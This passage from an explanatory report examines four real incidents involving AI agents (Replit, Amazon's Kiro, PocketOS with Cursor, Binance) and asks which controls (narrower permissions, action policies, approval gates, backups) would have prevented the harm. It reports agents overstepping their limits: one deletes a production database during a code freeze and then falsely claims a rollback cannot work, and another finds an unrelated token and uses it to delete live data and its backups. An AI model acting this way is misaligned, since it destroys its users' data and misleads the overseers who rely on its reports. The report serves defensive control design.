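| The bank shows four large payments and the agent's log three; staff share the account, and nobody approved the fourth | Undecidable until another record shows who sent it |
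| The bank statement covers every payment the agent could make, and each large one matches an earlier approval | Supported |

One unapproved payment contradicts the claim that every payment was approved, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every payment. Zhao proves that the agent's own log can never support the claim, even if somebody has signed the log and stored its hashes elsewhere, because an agent that made one more unapproved payment and left it out would produce exactly the same log.

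The approval has to come from a separate record for the same reason. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the company's authorization server holds no permission for it. The policy requires permission from that server, so the email violates it. The records can't show whether the user meant to send the email.

Zhao hasn't tested the method on real records, and leaves out issues a professional auditor would have to handle, such as sampling and the auditor's independence. A verdict of "supported" also wouldn't show that Okafor looked at the scan before approving 12,400.

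## Incidents involving deployed agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated companies and prepared tests. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, however, AI tools with real permissions contributed to real damage, and someone directly involved published an account. In three of them, coding agents reportedly deleted live data or a working system. In the fourth, thieves who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used one of the company's own AI tools.

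### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software industry community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which held his company's live data.

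The agent was working on the development version of the application, where programmers test changes, but its permissions extended to the live data. Both of Lemkin's rules were written instructions to the model, and the press accounts mention no software that checked a deletion before it ran.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack quotes Replit documentation, according to which a rollback also undoes database changes. A less persistent user might have given up on data that still existed. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and rated the disaster at 95 out of 100, but such statements are weak evidence of what caused it.

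Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development and production databases and improved its rollback system. It also started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

### Amazon: an approval rule that did not apply

In December 2025, customers in one AWS region lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, attributed the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Reuters, citing the newspaper, reports that it lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder, engineers had let Kiro deal with a problem, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

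Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that the agent was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. If that is right, the same deletion could need two approvals or none, depending on whose access the agent was using.

In a statement, Amazon rejects the newspaper's account of the cause and blames "misconfigured access controls", which it says could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It adds that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon does not say in the statement whether Kiro made the change. The two accounts differ mainly over blame, because in both, someone's access was too broad.

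Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that engineers could previously get access without it. The company also wrote an internal post-mortem, according to The Decoder. The public accounts don't reveal what instructions Kiro had, exactly what the misconfigured role permitted, or whether anyone was watching when the deletion began.

### PocketOS: a token from an unrelated file

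PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login details did not match.

The agent searched for another way in and found a token, a string of characters that gives software access to an account, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway, the company that hosted the database, did not limit tokens to particular operations, so this one could do almost anything in the account. The agent used a single request to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

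Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both required the agent to be careful. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, which Crane treats as a confession. But the one safety rule the agent quoted at length forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so a policy engine applying that rule literally would have allowed the deletion. Another rule was never to guess, which nobody could turn into a deterministic check.

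Railway's safeguard outside the model covered only deletions made through its website, where users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Deletions through its API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the agent "skipped past" the company's protections by using an old part of the API.

Railway's documentation described such a deletion, although its chief executive told Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to deletions made through the website.

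Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. Crane's post does not say whether PocketOS had switched them on.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API could now also be undone for 48 hours. The change does not limit what a token can do, so an agent with a similar token could presumably still take a service offline until somebody restored it.

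### Binance: an AI tool on the way to the wallets

According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June 2026, when an engineer installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they got into a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview.

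Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) summarises Binance's preliminary report. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to reach the systems of two more engineers, where they found a token that could install software on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to reach the service that signs transfers and emptied wallets from there.

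These accounts omit most of the information needed to assess the AI tool, including what it was permitted to do, what instructions it had, and whether any policy check stood between it and the engineers' systems. It is also unclear whether a model chose any of the actions, because the attackers may have used the tool only as a connection to other computers.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a security company. He considers the AI tool the only new element in the attack and lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the familiar ones.

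Binance's withdrawal control also covered only one route for moving funds. Binance moved to suspend withdrawals after it noticed the abnormal transfers, but the attackers had created authorisations that let them transfer funds outside the normal withdrawal system. The last unauthorised transfer went through almost four hours after the first. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and the wallet systems, replaced devices, revoked credentials and hired outside experts to review its findings. Radar Digital's summary does not describe how the new AI tool differs from the old one.

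### Which control would have mattered

The judgments below are inferences from the published accounts.

| Incident | Narrower permission | Policy on the action | Approval gate | Backup or undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented it | Probably, if it covered deletions | Probably | Existed, and Lemkin recovered the data |
| Amazon | Probably | Too little detail to tell | Existed, but reportedly did not apply | Might have shortened the outage |
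| PocketOS | Would have blocked this deletion | Yes, if Railway's API enforced it | Yes, if the agent could not complete it | Would have limited the loss |
| Binance | Probably, for the deployment token; unknown for the AI tool | Perhaps a limit on total transfers | Too little detail to tell | Cannot reverse a transfer |

The case for narrower permissions is the strongest because they work even when the model misbehaves and the reviewer is inattentive. Without access to the live database, Replit's agent could not have damaged it, whether or not it obeyed the freeze. If the PocketOS agent's token had been limited to web domains, its attempt to delete storage would have produced an error. Companies could apply this ordinary access control long before agents existed.

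Whether a policy on the action would have helped depends on where the software enforced it. The PocketOS agent sent its request from a terminal with a general-purpose web command, so a gateway for tool calls would have missed it. Railway's API was a better place to enforce the policy because it received deletion requests regardless of which program sent them.

For Binance, the equivalent place was the signing service. The attackers moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. An hourly cap on total outgoing transfers might have reduced the loss, as a daily limit does for refunds. But exchanges also make large legitimate transfers, and it is unclear from accounts of the incident whether Binance already had such a cap.

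Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, but one of the forms Crane suggests is typing the volume's name, which an agent can do as easily as a person. A message to someone's phone would be safer, as long as the agent can't read it. The approver also needs to know which system the action will affect. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and a hurried person shown the same request might have made the same assumption.

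Backups and undo windows can restore deleted data even when every judgment before the deletion was wrong, provided that the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS's most recent backups didn't meet that condition. Backups and undo windows help less with outages and very little once money has been transferred out, although by 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen funds.

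### What case reports leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents. When a permission check stops an agent from deleting something, the event is logged but doesn't make the news. Constantin's article gives one sentence to the 57 suspected North Korean threats that Binance said it had stopped in 2026, and that count isn't limited to threats involving AI tools. Nobody publishes how many agents hold similarly broad permissions and have done no harm so far.

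Many failures also get little attention. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports that an AI agent, asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database's storage and set up an empty replacement. The post received no replies, though it describes much the same kind of loss as Crane's. Crane had a public following and a dramatic written confession to quote. Companies may not notice less obvious errors, such as an agent overpaying a supplier, so these may never be reported even on a support forum.

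Those who publish accounts of these incidents also have a stake in them. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway promotes its service to users of coding agents, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he blamed Cursor and Railway. Their statements can still be informative, especially when the parties admit something unflattering, as Railway did about its API.

Even honest early accounts can be wrong or incomplete. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, mentions a compromised laptop but no AI tool. Someone cataloguing AI incidents that day would have had no reason to include the theft. Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data, so copies of the post still describe three months of bookings as lost.

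Incident databases can preserve such errors or introduce new ones. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database lists press reports about Kiro alongside Amazon's rebuttal. Several of those reports repeat the same Financial Times article, so they add little evidence beyond it.

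How an agent would have responded to a refusal is the hardest thing to infer. The PocketOS agent had already responded to one obstacle by searching for another credential. If using the domain token had produced an error, the agent might have stopped and asked Crane for help, or it might have kept looking and found a more powerful token in another file.
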